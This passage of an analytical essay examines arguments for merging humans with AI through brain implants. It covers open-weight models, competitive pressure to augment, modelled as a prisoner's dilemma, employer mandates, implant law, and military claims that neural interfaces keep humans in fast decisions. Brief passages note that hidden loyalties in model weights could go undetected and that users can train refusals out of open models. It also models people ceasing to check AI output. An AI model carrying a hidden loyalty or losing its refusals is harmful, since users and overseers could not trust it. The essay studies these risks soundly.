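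This also explains why Buterin rejects dispersal without defence. Where attack is easier, he expects either a catastrophe or someone who makes himself everyone's protector and never gives up the position. He also rejects the freedom tag, because he thinks the centre is often the source of the danger. His example is the World Health Organization, which he says failed for years to acknowledge that Covid is airborne. The objection has some force, because a world government's mistakes would apply everywhere. But it doesn't show that defence will win, and air filtering wouldn't protect people from the easy nuclear weapons in Bostrom's example.

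Buterin's argument against *Star Trek* also counts against his own proposal. He writes that in a universe with any competition, civilisations where humans cede control would outperform those where humans insist on keeping it. A merged system that waits for a person at every step also keeps humans in control. He expects BCIs to cut the time needed to exchange messages with a machine from seconds to milliseconds, but the person still needs time to think, as roon objected. A rival AI that didn't wait for anyone might therefore outperform the merged system for the same reason it would outperform a starship captain.

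He seems to recognise that defence may not be ready in time. If liability wasn't enough, he would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two. Industrial AI chips would stop working unless they received weekly signatures from three international bodies. The same signatures would unlock every chip, so no government could keep its own machines running while it shut down everyone else's. This does more to disperse power than most of his BCI proposals, without requiring anybody to merge.

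### Models that people run themselves

Some of the conditions would be much easier to meet if people ran their AI on their own machines. A company that releases an open model publishes its weights, the numbers produced by training, and anyone with suitable hardware can then run or modify the model. The company can't change a copy on someone's own computer or cut off their access to it, and it needn't know what they ask. If their implant worked with any model, they could also switch to a different AI without surgery.

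Open weights would not prove the model was loyal to her. A trained model consists of billions of numbers that nobody can read like a contract, so a hidden loyalty could go undetected even after the weights were published. Publication would at least let many independent experts look for it. She would also still depend on whoever made her implant and chips, and only a few companies can make the most advanced chips.

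Local hardware is usually less powerful, too. Buterin's rule of thumb is that a laptop will probably be able to do in five years what a supercomputer can do today. If the computing power behind the best AI doubled every year, someone relying on a laptop five years behind would always have a thirty-second of what the leaders had. She might get excellent help with her taxes and her health, but still be unable to defend herself against a company that wanted to manipulate her. Neighbours could pool their money to run a larger machine, though they would then have to agree on who controlled it.

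The rule also means that a dangerous ability won't stay with a few companies for long, which is why Buterin regards restrictions on large computers as a stopgap. A company that hosts an AI can refuse to help a user design a virus and can close the user's account. Once the company has published the weights, the user can keep a copy and train the refusals out of it. User control therefore protects a billion people from their suppliers but makes it harder for anyone to stop the thousand malicious users. Everyone else would have Buterin's five years to get the air filters and vaccines ready.

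## Competitive pressure to augment and what happens to those who decline

Musk promised that anyone who wanted an AI layer could have one, but he said much less about people who don't want one. In Phoenix's story, nobody orders the holdouts to get a chip, but working without a chip alongside a colleague who has one is now worse than having one.

### A race between two colleagues

Maria and Tom are accountants who compete for the same clients. An implant would cost each of them 1, which covers the price, the operation and the risk. If only one of them has it, that person takes business worth 3 from the other. If both have it, neither takes any business. The table gives Maria's result first and Tom's second:

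| | Tom declines | Tom augments |
|---|---|---|
| Maria declines | 0, 0 | −3, 2 |
| Maria augments | 2, −3 | −1, −1 |

If Tom declines, Maria gets 2 by augmenting and 0 by declining. If Tom augments, she gets −1 by augmenting and −3 by declining. She does better by augmenting whatever Tom does, and the same is true for him. So they both have the operation, share the clients as before, and end up worse off by 1 than if both had declined. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Each would prefer that neither had an implant, but neither can bring that about by declining alone.

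In *Enhancement and Equality*, Bognar (2012) uses a game with the same structure, in which parents can buy a gene therapy that makes their children taller. Tall people tend to earn more, but if every child is tall, none has an advantage and the parents have wasted their money. Bognar adds that the race harms poorer families more, even if everyone pays the same price, because they have to give up more important things to pay it.

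The result changes if the implant also benefits Maria in ways that don't depend on Tom, such as never forgetting a name and finishing work by three o'clock. If these absolute benefits are worth 2 to each of them, they both get −1 + 2 = 1 when they both augment, so they are better off than before. Any absolute benefit above 1 has this effect. With a benefit of 2, Maria also gives up more by refusing the implant, 4 instead of 2.

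Some people could still lose. If Maria hates the idea of a device in her head so much that the implant lowers her payoff by 4 instead of 1, she gets 2 − 4 = −2 when they both augment. But she gets −3 if she alone declines, so she has the operation anyway. An observer who saw her freely choose the implant might conclude that she wanted it.

But competition doesn't always push everyone into augmenting. In a second model, Bognar has two people compete for a prize worth 1 and adds a social cost, c, that they bear if both augment. If only one augments, she takes the whole prize, and if neither does, they share it. If both augment, each gets (1 − c)/2. When c is 2, that comes to −½, which is worse than letting the other person win. In a large population, the share who augment settles at 1/c, so half augment when c is 2 and a quarter when c is 4.

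Bognar expects the better-off to augment because they can bear the risk. Phoenix's prediction that the holdouts will all give in therefore holds only if the social harms of augmentation stay fairly low. If widespread implants made everyone much easier to hack, for example, an elite might augment while the majority sensibly declined.

### How much of the benefit depends on others going without

A positional good is one whose value to a person depends on other people not having it. Height and a place at a famous university are both partly positional. Resistance to disease mostly isn't, since a healthy person isn't worse off when her neighbours are healthy too.

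Bostrom and Sandberg (2009), in *Cognitive Enhancement*, argue that most mental abilities are not purely positional. A good memory is useful even among people with good memories, and someone who becomes cleverer may solve a problem that affects everyone. The philosopher Allen Buchanan thinks the enhancements most likely to spread are those that make people more productive, so governments might want to promote them as they promote education. According to Bognar, Buchanan also expects network effects, where an enhancement becomes more valuable as more people have it. For example, many cleverer people could do things that a few could not.

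Bognar accepts that all this is possible but replies that a good can be partly useful in itself and still leave everyone worse off if the competitive part of its value is large enough. In terms of the accountants' game, Buchanan thinks the absolute benefit is well above 1, and Bognar thinks nobody can know before the technology exists. Bognar seems right about implants, since nobody has yet shown that one makes a healthy person better at her job.

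The merger argument is harder to place in this dispute, because its advocates want people to keep their influence as well as become more productive. Influence is almost purely positional. If Maria's share of control over a two-person firm rises from a half to two-thirds, Tom's falls to a third. Advocates would answer that the real competitor is AI, and that Maria and Tom can together keep a share of control that machines would otherwise take. That would be a very large absolute benefit for both of them, but only if merged people added something to what AI does alone and directed it towards their own goals. The two accountants would compete with each other in the same way even if neither condition held.

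Bostrom and Sandberg admit that a voluntary enhancement may still be hard to avoid. Passengers might prefer airlines whose pilots take drugs to stay alert, and pilots who refused would struggle to find work. They compare this with literacy. Governments force children to learn to read, employers shut out people who can't, and reading changes how the brain handles language, yet hardly anyone objects. They think society may become less willing to support people who refuse enhancements as these become cheap and accepted.

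The comparison with literacy shows that heavy social pressure isn't always wrong. But someone who learned to read in 1970 can still read today without a new operation or a company's permission, and someone with an implant may need both. In *Enhancement and Obsolescence*, Sparrow (2015) asks what would happen if enhancements went out of date as fast as phones do. Each group of young people would have better abilities than the group a few years older. Sparrow thinks the time a person spends at her peak relative to others, which might now be 20 or 30 years, could shrink to two or three years in her early twenties. He calls the result an "enhanced rat race" and argues that it could happen even if people wanted the enhancements for benefits that don't depend on outdoing others.

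Implants are one of Sparrow's main examples, because removing an old device may leave scar tissue or damage the nerves that a new one needs. Free implants for all wouldn't solve the problem, since the state would have to re-equip the whole population every few years. Musk's plan avoids part of this difficulty because the AI would run in the cloud and could improve without surgery, but the electrodes would still age. Suppose each replacement takes another 1 from both Maria and Tom and only lets them keep up with each other. The first replacement would cancel their gain of 1, and the second would leave them with a loss. Sparrow concedes that slower progress would be much easier to live with, because people already accept that younger colleagues will gradually overtake them.

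The philosopher Nicholas Agar is more concerned about people who are never augmented. He accepts moderate enhancement, which keeps people within or just beyond the present human range, but rejects radical enhancement, which takes them far beyond it. *Weak transhumanism* (Brennan, 2023) summarises his view that ordinary scientists would have to accept the discoveries of radically enhanced ones without understanding them, and would lose much of the point of their work. Even if the augmented benefited enough to make the average gain high, that wouldn't answer Agar's concern about the unaugmented.

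Brennan proposes reaching radical enhancement through many moderate steps spread over generations, so that nobody moves far from her own starting point. This might keep people intelligible to one another for longer, but Musk rejected even genetic enhancement as too slow.

### What writers expect for people who decline

In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), Ray Kurzweil calls the holdouts, who still think with unaided biological neurons, "mostly original substrate humans", or MOSHs. In his 2099, they can't take a meaningful part in conversations with people who have implants. Enhanced artists make some art that a MOSH could in principle appreciate, though they don't always share it. Nobody harms the MOSHs, because the machines respect humans for having created them. The MOSHs therefore depend completely on the goodwill Kurzweil assumes the machines will have.

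Kevin Warwick, a British cybernetics professor, had electrodes implanted in the nerves of his left arm in 2002 and used them to move a robotic hand on the other side of the Atlantic. His wife had a similar implant, and when she moved her hand he felt a pulse. In Scientific American's *Self-Experimenters*, he guessed that people who refused implants would be "some sort of subspecies", in the position cows are in today. Boran's *Where man and machine will meet* quotes him asking "why should augmented humans listen to what humans have to say?"

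Warwick's *Homo Technologicus* (2016) describes an imagined scene in which a cow walks into a room full of people and moos. They remove her without discussing what she might be suggesting, and soon afterwards somebody kills her. Warwick expects augmented people to treat an ordinary human who objects to their plans the same way.

This is Musk's house-cat argument with augmented people in place of the AI, and a harsher ending. It has the same gap, because being much cleverer than someone doesn't determine whether you care about her. The first augmented people would also have parents and friends without implants, whereas the people in Warwick's room have no such ties to the cow. Those ties could weaken in later generations. But if Warwick is right, merging would protect only those who merged, and they would keep everyone else as pets or livestock.

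In *Humanity's End*, Agar fears that radically enhancing some people could lead to a tyranny of posthumans over humans. He contrasts this with the sociologist James Hughes's hope that enhanced and unenhanced people could live together in a democracy. For that to happen, the enhanced would have to keep treating the unenhanced as fellow citizens after no longer needing their votes or work.

As Brennan explains it, Agar argues that radically enhanced people might come to think of ordinary humans as most people now think of animals. People use animals in medical experiments and rescue humans before animals after a disaster, and most think this is justified because humans have a higher moral status. The enhanced would not have to be cruel to reason the same way about ordinary humans. Agar presents this as a risk people should not run, rather than a prediction.

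*Could it be permissible to prevent the existence of morally enhanced people?*, a reply to Agar, distinguishes morally wrong harms from permissible ones. If enhancement made people morally better as well as cleverer, they would be unlikely to inflict wrongful harms. This is reassuring only if someone knows how to improve people morally, and an implant that connects a person to a clever AI wouldn't automatically do that. Permissible harms could also be serious. For example, an augmented accountant could, without doing anything wrong, put an unaugmented one out of work by doing a better job and winning all her clients.

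A more modest hope is that people who decline could live as the Amish do. More than 400,000 Amish live in North America, and their numbers double about every twenty years. Each community decides which devices to allow based on whether they would damage its way of life, and many let members use a telephone in a shed but not in the house. The law also accommodates them. In *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), the US Supreme Court ruled that Amish parents needn't send their children to school after the eighth grade.

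The majority needs less affection for the minority under the Amish model than under Kurzweil's, because it only has to tolerate the minority and respect its property. But the minority must also earn a living. Amish families buy farmland with money they make by selling food, furniture and building work to outsiders. If AI pushed the price of such work down to the cost of computing, as it does in Restrepo's model, they would struggle to outbid data centre developers for land. The Amish also rely on the wider society for military defence and hospitals.

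Even a successful Amish community controls little beyond its own affairs. That might satisfy someone who wanted to be left alone. But Musk and Altman want people to have a say in where civilisation goes, and people who declined to augment and lived as the Amish do would have given up most of that say.

### What people say they want

In November 2021 the Pew Research Center surveyed 10,260 American adults about a brain chip that would let people process information much faster and more accurately. Only 20 per cent said they would want one, and 78 per cent would not. Widespread use would be bad for society according to 56 per cent, and good according to 13 per cent. Support was higher for medical implants, with 77 per cent in favour of using them to help paralysed people move. If the enhancing chip became common, 60 per cent expected that people would feel pressure to get it.

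Pew's results are now mainly of historical interest, because the survey took place before ChatGPT was released and before Neuralink implanted a device in a person. Answers about an imaginary chip may also poorly predict what people would do once a colleague had a real one. Still, the survey shows that wide adoption would probably require many people to change their minds or, like Maria, act against their preferences.

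People may be more willing to accept augmentation when it gives their children a competitive advantage. In 2023 Michelle Meyer and colleagues published a survey that asked 6,823 Americans about ways to raise a child's chance of attending one of the top 100 colleges from 3 to 5 per cent. If the methods were safe and free, 38 per cent said they would be more likely than not to choose among embryos by genetic screening, and 28 per cent said the same about gene editing. The benefit is close to purely positional, because places at these colleges are limited and every child who gains one this way takes it from another.

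The use of stimulants such as Ritalin and Adderall shows how students have actually behaved. Sean McCabe and colleagues surveyed 10,904 students at 119 American colleges in 2001 and found that only 4.1 per cent had taken a prescription stimulant without a prescription in the past year. The rate ranged from zero to 25 per cent across colleges and was higher where admission was more competitive. This is consistent with competitive pressure, but the colleges also differed in other ways, and students with lower grades were more likely to use the drugs.

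In 2008, *Nature* polled its readers about cognition-enhancing drugs, and 1,400 people in 60 countries replied. A third said they would feel pressure to give their children such drugs if other children at school were taking them. Readers chose whether to answer, so the poll doesn't measure how common the feeling is among parents generally.

The drugs may not even give healthy people an advantage. In 2023 Elizabeth Bowman and colleagues gave 40 volunteers three stimulants and a placebo on different occasions, and asked them to choose the most valuable set of items that would fit in a bag. On the drugs, people spent more time and made more moves, but chose less valuable sets on average. People can therefore race to adopt an enhancement that doesn't work, as long as they believe it does.

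### When employers require AI

Employers have begun to press staff directly to adopt the loosest kind of merger, everyday reliance on AI software. In April 2025 Tobi Lütke, chief executive of Shopify, told staff that using AI was now a "baseline expectation". The company would ask about it in performance reviews, and teams that wanted more staff would first have to show why AI couldn't do the work. Later that year Brian Armstrong, who runs the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, described ordering his engineers to start using AI coding tools within a week. He called a Saturday meeting for those who hadn't, and dismissed some who had no good excuse. Business Insider reported in November 2025 that Meta would assess employees on their "AI-driven impact" from 2026.

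These cases support Phoenix's view that holding out will be difficult, but the mechanism is different. In his story, holdouts change their minds when they see how well the colleague with the chip is doing. If AI had helped Coinbase's engineers that much, Armstrong would hardly have needed to threaten them. They may only have been slow to change their habits, or the firm may have stood to gain more than they did. The second explanation would fit Shen and Tamkin's finding that programmers who used AI learned less about the library they were working with.

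A reluctant employee can also satisfy a chatbot mandate by opening the program occasionally and ignoring its suggestions, but she couldn't partly comply with an order to have brain surgery.

Erler and Müller think civilians are unlikely to be coerced into accepting invasive brain implants in the foreseeable future, whereas soldiers have to follow orders. They suggest that forcing someone to have an implant could violate her right to bodily integrity. They are less sure that it is wrong in itself for an employer to require a headset that reads brain activity through the scalp to help staff concentrate, since employers already require training courses. They think the better objections concern privacy and freedom from interference with one's own mind. They also doubt that current headsets can distinguish a worker concentrating on her work from one concentrating on her phone. If the headsets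 can't, it would be unfair to reward or punish workers based on the readings.

Erler and Müller's distinction between surgery and headsets is sensible when an employer orders workers to augment themselves. But Maria's employer can pressure her to get an implant without ordering her to. If it pays all its accountants by the number of accounts they complete, she could be unable to pay her rent without an implant.

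### The legal right to refuse

Several American states already forbid compulsory implants. Wisconsin passed the first such law in 2006. It allows fines of up to $10,000 a day for requiring another person to have a microchip implanted. North Dakota, California, Missouri and others followed. The legislators were mostly worried about identification tags like those vets put in dogs, and some of the laws cover only such tags. Missouri's covers "personal identification microchip technology", so an employer could argue that it doesn't apply to a device for controlling a computer.

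Indiana's 2020 law is broader. It covers many kinds of electronic and medical devices, and forbids employers to make an implant a condition of a job, a particular position, or extra pay and benefits. Under this law, a firm couldn't offer a bonus to everyone with a chip, but it could offer one to everyone who completed 50 accounts a week, even if only people with chips could do it.

Federal law protects some people who refuse workplace technology for religious reasons. Beverly Butcher, a coal miner in West Virginia, believed his employer's hand scanner was connected with the Mark of the Beast in the Book of Revelation. The company wouldn't excuse him from using it, although it let two miners with injured hands enter a number on a keypad instead. In 2017 an appeals court upheld an award to him of more than half a million dollars. Butcher could do his job just as well with the keypad, so excusing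 him would have cost the company almost nothing. An accountant who refused an implant and completed half as many accounts as a result would be asking the employer for a much larger concession.

UNESCO's member states adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology in November 2025. In it, they ask governments to protect mental privacy and freedom of thought, warn against using neurotechnology to monitor employees' productivity, and insist on explicit consent. They also advise against non-medical use in children, which matters if Sparrow is right that some implants will work best when surgeons fit them early. The recommendation isn't legally binding, and the United States, where Neuralink is based, has announced that it will leave UNESCO at the end of 2026.

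Requiring consent also does little about competitive pressure. If Maria understands the risks, signs the form and has the operation because Tom has had it, she has consented by any ordinary legal standard. The state laws on implants also don't help an engineer who doesn't want to use a chatbot.

The right to refuse doesn't change the payoffs in the accountants' game, so Maria still gets −3 if she exercises it. In the original version, where the implant has no absolute benefit, a ban or a tax of more than 2 on augmenting would make both of them decline. Bognar discusses bans but leans toward wider access, perhaps through public health services. This would help people who want an enhancement and can't afford it, but it would increase the pressure on those who don't want one. To protect them, a government would have to reduce what they lose by declining, for example by reserving some work for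 people without implants or by paying everyone an income that didn't depend on keeping up with augmented workers.

### The race after everyone has merged

Maria and Tom still compete after they both have implants, and each must now decide how much of the AI's work to check. Suppose checking takes half of Maria's day. If she stops and Tom doesn't, she can serve twice as many clients and takes business worth 3 from him, but she gives up her say over what the AI does in her name, which she values at 1. These are the same numbers as in the original table, with "stops checking" replacing "augments". So they both stop, share the clients as before, and no longer direct the work they got implants to keep control of.

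Careful checking might instead win Maria clients, as long as she caught mistakes that the AI missed. The experiments on human-AI teams suggest that she might lose this advantage once the AI was better at the work than she was.

Kitamura assumes that people will put their identity and genuine consent first, and adopt only as much augmentation as they need to keep up with AI. In his model, such a person eventually falls behind if her only augmentation is an implant. Someone who stopped insisting on genuine consent could keep up for longer, and would take clients from everyone who still behaved as Kitamura assumes.

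Accountants could agree to keep checking the AI's work, and their professional body could expel those who didn't. This rule would be easier to enforce on people who work at screens, because an inspector can find out whether an accountant opened a file and how long she spent on it. It would be much harder to tell whether Maria had considered a decision that passed through her implant in a fraction of a second. Maria herself might not know whether she had considered it if the AI's conclusions felt like her own thoughts, as Musk hopes they will.

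## Military arguments for linking brains to machines that act at machine speed

A professional body can expel an accountant who stops checking her AI's work, but nobody can expel an enemy whose weapons fire without waiting for a person. Some defence researchers therefore expect war to push people out of decisions, and a few of them propose a military version of the merger argument to keep people in:

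1. Weapons and cyberattacks increasingly act at machine speed, which is too fast for an unaided person to follow and approve each step.
2. A force that waits for human approval will lose to one that doesn't.
3. It is unacceptable to let machines decide by themselves whom to kill.
4. A neural interface can make a person fast enough to keep up.

Therefore armed forces should connect their operators' brains to their machines.

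Binnendijk, Marler and Bartels come closest to making the full argument in *Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2020), a report for the RAND Corporation, a think tank that does much of its work for the US government. They write that if AI speeds up war as some American and Chinese scholars predict, a brain-computer interface may be "the only way" to keep people effectively engaged in decisions. They also quote Musk's remark in Dubai about the control problem, but their argument doesn't depend on superintelligence, because a fairly simple computer can already react faster than a person.

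### In, on and out of the loop

Military writers distinguish three positions a person can have in relation to a weapon. She is in the loop if the weapon picks a target and then waits for her to approve the attack. She is on the loop if the weapon attacks by itself while she watches and can stop it. She is out of the loop if it attacks and she cannot intervene.

A person can officially be "on the loop", supervising a weapon with the power to stop it, yet have no control in practice. If the weapon fires half a second after choosing a target, and its supervisor needs several seconds to understand the choice, she can't judge that shot in time to stop it.

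The argument is right that some attacks happen too fast for people to respond. A rocket-propelled grenade fired from 100 metres away reaches a tank in about half a second, so some tanks carry systems that shoot grenades down automatically. In January 2003, the number of computers infected by the Slammer worm initially doubled every 8.5 seconds. If an administrator had taken nine seconds to approve each countermeasure during that early period, the number of infected computers would have roughly doubled before each approval.

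### What the military documents claim

DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for high-risk research, has funded much of the relevant work. Its *Nonsurgical Neural Interfaces Could Significantly Expand Use of Neurotechnology* (2018) announced N3, a programme to develop an interface for able-bodied service members. According to Military Embedded Systems, the programme was meant to help people keep pace with faster and more complex missions. DARPA's *Six Paths to the Nonsurgical Future of Brain-Machine Interfaces* (2019) named the six organisations that would try to build one. Two of them, Battelle and Carnegie Mellon University, each received nearly $20 million over four years, according to the McGowan Institute for Regenerative Medicine. In IEEE Spectrum's *DARPA Funds Ambitious Brain-Machine Interface Program*, a researcher on one of the funded teams called the four-year schedule "aggressive".

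DARPA's *Next-Generation Nonsurgical Neurotechnology* describes a planned portable device that would read from and write to 16 separate channels in 16 cubic millimetres of brain tissue within 50 milliseconds, without surgery. Operators would use it to control drones or defend computer networks. The page now marks the programme as complete without reporting any results, so it is evidence that the Pentagon wanted such a device, but not that anybody built one.

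*Cyborg Soldier 2050* (Emanuel, Walper and colleagues, 2019) is a forecast, requested by a Pentagon research office, of how machines inside the body might change war over the following 30 years. It isn't official policy. The group considered enhanced eyes, enhanced ears and a suit of light-emitting threads that could move a soldier's limbs, but they thought a two-way link to the brain would matter most. They expected specialists such as pilots, drone operators and special forces to be using neural implants by 2030. That is less than four years away, and no armed force is publicly known to have put one in a healthy operator.

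RAND's researchers tested demand for the technology in a one-day game in July 2018. They gave military and technical experts poker chips, each representing an imagined BCI capability, and asked which they would use to clear a building and to respond to an ambush. The players often chose a BCI over conventional methods, especially for making decisions with machines and for controlling drones directly. But many of those with operational experience still wanted a human with a rifle to do the shooting inside the building, because the job needed judgement and accountability.

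The game shows that experts would like these devices if they worked, but not that the devices would be fast enough, since the chips represented technology nobody had built. When the researchers added automated enemy weapons to the ambush, the players questioned whether a BCI could make up for the time people need to decide. Marler, who co-wrote the report, told Breaking Defense (2020) that BCIs had practical uses but needed much more work.

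The UK Ministry of Defence's *Human Augmentation* (2021), written with Germany's defence planning office, describes people as central to war but also its "weakest link". It predicts that those who best combine people with machines will win future wars. It also suggests that national interest may eventually force countries to augment their people, because those that refuse could lose influence to those that don't. But the paper describes brain interfaces as technically immature, and says that helping soldiers sleep and eat better would bring large gains at much lower cost. Like the American forecast, it isn't official policy.

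### What is known about China

Western writers often cite China as the reason to hurry, but the public evidence is thin. Binnendijk and colleagues report that devices that monitor workers' brain activity were becoming common in Chinese factories, public transport and the military. These devices might detect that a driver is tired, but they wouldn't let a commander think at machine speed. Erler and Müller cite a 2019 report that both the Chinese and American armed forces were considering brain-computer interfaces for silent communication and faster decisions.

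In December 2021 the US Commerce Department restricted exports to China's Academy of Military Medical Sciences and 11 of its institutes. It accused them of using biotechnology for military purposes, including "purported brain-control weaponry", but published no details of any working device. In 2025 seven Chinese government departments issued a plan to develop a brain-computer interface industry. The plan emphasises medicine and other civilian uses, but an army could adapt what the industry produces.

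Emanuel and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in the case for racing. Most of their group believed that rivals would accept technologies that Americans would reject on ethical grounds, but this belief rested on anecdotes and nobody had verified it.

The most recent military writing adds little about actual programmes. Small Wars Journal's *Forging the Future Soldier* (2026) lists cyborg enhancements alongside exoskeletons and genetic engineering as innovations that could improve soldiers' performance. Much of the money is now in civilian companies. Merge Labs' seed round alone was more than 12 times what Battelle or Carnegie Mellon received from N3. RAND's researchers had expected commercial work to take the lead and hoped soldiers would trust a device more once civilians were using it.

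### A camera that uses its operator's brain

A system that DARPA tested more than a decade ago provides better evidence than the forecasts. In 2007, the Pentagon began work on binoculars for soldiers that could draw on the brain's ability to spot danger, which led to the Cognitive Technology Threat Warning System (CT2WS). HRL Laboratories' *DARPA Announces Success of Cognitive Technology Threat Warning System (CT2WS)* (2011) describes its main parts as a 120-megapixel video camera with a 120-degree view, software that picks out possible threats, and a cap that records the operator's electrical brain activity through the scalp (EEG).

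The software flags anything suspicious, which might be a vehicle, a bird or a swaying branch. It shows these images to the operator at about ten a second, according to Edge AI and Vision Alliance's *High Resolution, Human Cognition*. Nobody could press a button for each image at that speed. But when people notice something they are looking for, their brains produce a distinctive signal roughly a third of a second later. The cap detects this signal, and the computer identifies which image caused it.

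*Linking human brainwaves, improved sensors and cognitive algorithms to improve target detection* (2012), a DARPA release, reports tests in desert, tropical and open country. The camera and software produced 810 false alarms an hour on their own, but only five an hour with an operator wearing an EEG cap. The system handled 2,304 target events an hour and recognised 91 per cent of targets. Adding a portable radar raised detection to 100 per cent, according to Military Embedded Systems' *DARPA surveillance system uses EEG for image filtering*.

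These figures come from the agency that paid for the system, but they are impressive and support the machine-speed argument. The person clearly improved on the software, as the contribution premise requires, and did so faster than her hands would have allowed.

Image recognition has improved enormously since 2012, so a modern version of the CT2WS software might produce few enough false alarms to make the operator unnecessary. The brain signal also shows only that something caught the operator's attention, not whether the man in the picture is a soldier or a shepherd, or whether anyone should shoot him. CT2WS was a warning system, so somebody could look again before acting.

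### A time budget for one decision

Suppose a ship's radar detects a missile, and an operator has to approve firing at it. She notices the alert, works out what the object is, judges whether to fire, and presses a button. The times below are invented but plausible. In the second column, an interface that meets N3's 50-millisecond target replaces the button. In the third, a CT2WS-style system also reads her brain's first response, which eliminates most of the time she spends on recognition.

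| Step | Unaided (seconds) | Interface replaces the button | Interface also reads recognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing the alert | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Recognising the object | 3 | 3 | 0.4 |
| Judging whether to fire | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Pressing the button | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Total | 9 | 8.55 | 5.95 |

The simple interface saves less than half a second, as Amdahl's law would predict, so it changes the outcome only if the ship has between 8.55 and 9 seconds to respond. The better interface saves about three seconds but does not speed up her judgement, which now takes up 84 per cent of the total time.

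Goalkeeper, an automatic gun that several navies have used against missiles, reportedly takes 5.5 seconds to detect, track and destroy a missile flying at twice the speed of sound. The operator with the better interface would take longer than that just to give permission to fire.

The operator may not need to be so quick. A radar 20 metres above the sea can detect a missile flying five metres above the waves from about 28 kilometres away. At twice the speed of sound, the missile arrives in about 40 seconds. In that time, an unaided operator can judge up to four missiles, one after another. With the simple interface she can still judge only four, and with the better one she can judge six. If 20 missiles arrive together, none of these arrangements lets her judge each one separately.

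The crew could gain far more time by detecting the missile sooner. If an aircraft detected it 100 kilometres away, they would have about 147 seconds instead of 41. The extra 106 seconds is more than 200 times what the simple interface saves.

The budget is a weaker objection for tasks where giving the command is the slow part. An operator who wants to send a dozen drones down different streets might spend a minute clicking on a map, and an interface that could read her plan directly would save much of that time. Binnendijk and colleagues make a good case for this use, which would also leave her hands free. But the interface would help her carry out a decision she has already made, and the machine-speed argument depends on her making decisions faster.

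### The Patriot shootings of 2003

An advocate could reply that a well-trained operator with a good computer would need only one second for judgement, not five. Two accidents in the Iraq war show the danger of approving quickly.

On 23 March 2003, a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait when an American Patriot battery classified it as an anti-radar missile. The battery sent the electronic query that friendly aircraft are supposed to answer and got no reply. The Patriot crew, who had about a minute to decide, fired and killed the Tornado's two airmen.

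The British inquiry found that the army trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. It also concluded that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the plane as its flight path changed. A slower decision might have saved the airmen, whereas a crew linked to the computer by a brain interface would have fired sooner.

Ten days later another Patriot unit shot down an American F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Nathan White, after the unit's computer reported an incoming ballistic missile. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, recounts in his book *Army of None* that an officer ordered the launchers made ready but did not mean for them to fire. The system was in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as they were ready.

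Psychologists use the term "automation bias" for the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough scrutiny. The Patriot crews had some reason to trust the system, because it also engaged nine real Iraqi missiles during the war. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, according to a later review by the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon. If the computer misclassified only one sortie in 10,000 as a missile, it would raise about four false alarms alongside nine correct warnings, so almost a third of its warnings would be wrong.

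Human judgement is therefore most valuable where the pressure for speed is greatest. A person who approves whatever the computer reports adds only formal approval. To do better, she needs information the computer lacks, such as a call from air traffic control, and enough time to weigh it. The battery that shot down the Tornado was missing some of its communications equipment, so its crew had little to check the computer against. A brain interface that told them sooner that the computer had detected a missile wouldn't have helped.

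Reading an operator's recognition directly from her brain could make things worse. When she sees a shape that looks like a missile, her brain responds before she has had time to reconsider. If that response counted as permission to fire, the weapon would act on her first impression, and she would be treated as having made the decision. RAND's researchers share some of this concern. They doubt whether a decision made in the available time would allow "reasonable moral and ethical judgment", and they worry that closer links between people and machines would make it harder to establish who was responsible for a mistake.

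A neural interface might be more useful for stopping a weapon than for firing one. Binnendijk and colleagues mention that researchers have used EEG signals to correct robots' mistakes. A supervisor on the loop could perhaps halt an attack as soon as her brain registered that something was wrong, before she could explain what. She would still have to notice the mistake, and a false stop might lead to the loss of the ship, but her doubts would at least have more influence.

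The link itself would also give the enemy a target. BCIs depend on very weak electrical signals, and the RAND team points out that an adversary might jam them or hack the device. A weapon that loses contact with its operator's brain has to either stop, which gives the enemy an easy way to disarm it, or carry on without the operator's control. Russia and Ukraine have already made some drones able to finish an attack by themselves because jamming so often cuts the radio link to the pilot. An implant would not prevent this, because the break is between the pilot's equipment and the drone.

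### Keeping human judgement without an implant

Contrary to the assumption behind the argument's third premise, a faster human is not the only alternative to a machine that decides for itself, because a person can often make the decision earlier. Before a ship enters dangerous water, its captain can order the defences to fire at any small object that approaches below a certain height and above a certain speed. She can limit the order to an hour and to a stretch of sea with no civilian traffic. She has all day to think about the order, and the defences can then act on it in seconds. Network administrators similarly tell software to disconnect any computer that behaves as if a worm has infected it. They can accept the risk of a fast response because they can reconnect a harmless machine later.

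Advance approval works only as well as the description of the target. It works well for missiles, because almost nothing else flies like one. It works much less well for attacks on people, since a soldier can surrender and a civilian can pick up a rifle to move it out of the way. The International Committee of the Red Cross has therefore called for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people and on those whose effects nobody can predict, along with limits on where and how long others may operate. In 2023 the UN secretary-general asked governments to agree on a treaty by 2026. The United States and Russia have opposed a binding treaty, so one may not restrain the forces that matter most. The second premise therefore still holds for some weapons, but an implant would not help much with those either if the operator had no time to judge.

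American policy is looser than the machine-speed argument implies. Emanuel and colleagues write that the rules of engagement require a human in the loop for lethal action, but the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires only that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A captain who sets the limits in advance may meet that standard without approving each shot. The January 2023 revision kept this wording. It requires senior officials to review most new autonomous weapons, but exempts supervised systems that defend ships, vehicles or bases against sudden or massed attacks, provided they don't target people. So the policy already allows weapons to fire before a human approves the shot in the case where machine speed matters most.

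The question became a contract dispute in February 2026, when Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude in fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic argued that current AI models weren't reliable enough, while the Pentagon wanted to be free to use Claude for any lawful purpose. The dispute didn't change the directive's wording, but the Pentagon can rewrite the directive because it is department policy rather than an act of Congress. People who rely on it to keep humans involved are therefore relying on the Pentagon, which is under more pressure than any other organisation to remove humans.

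The governments have accepted a stricter rule for nuclear weapons. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use them. The Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov had shown why in September 1983, when his computers reported five incoming American missiles. He reasoned that a real attack would involve far more than five, and told his superiors it was a false alarm. He was right, and it helped that he knew how a war would probably start and had a few minutes to think.

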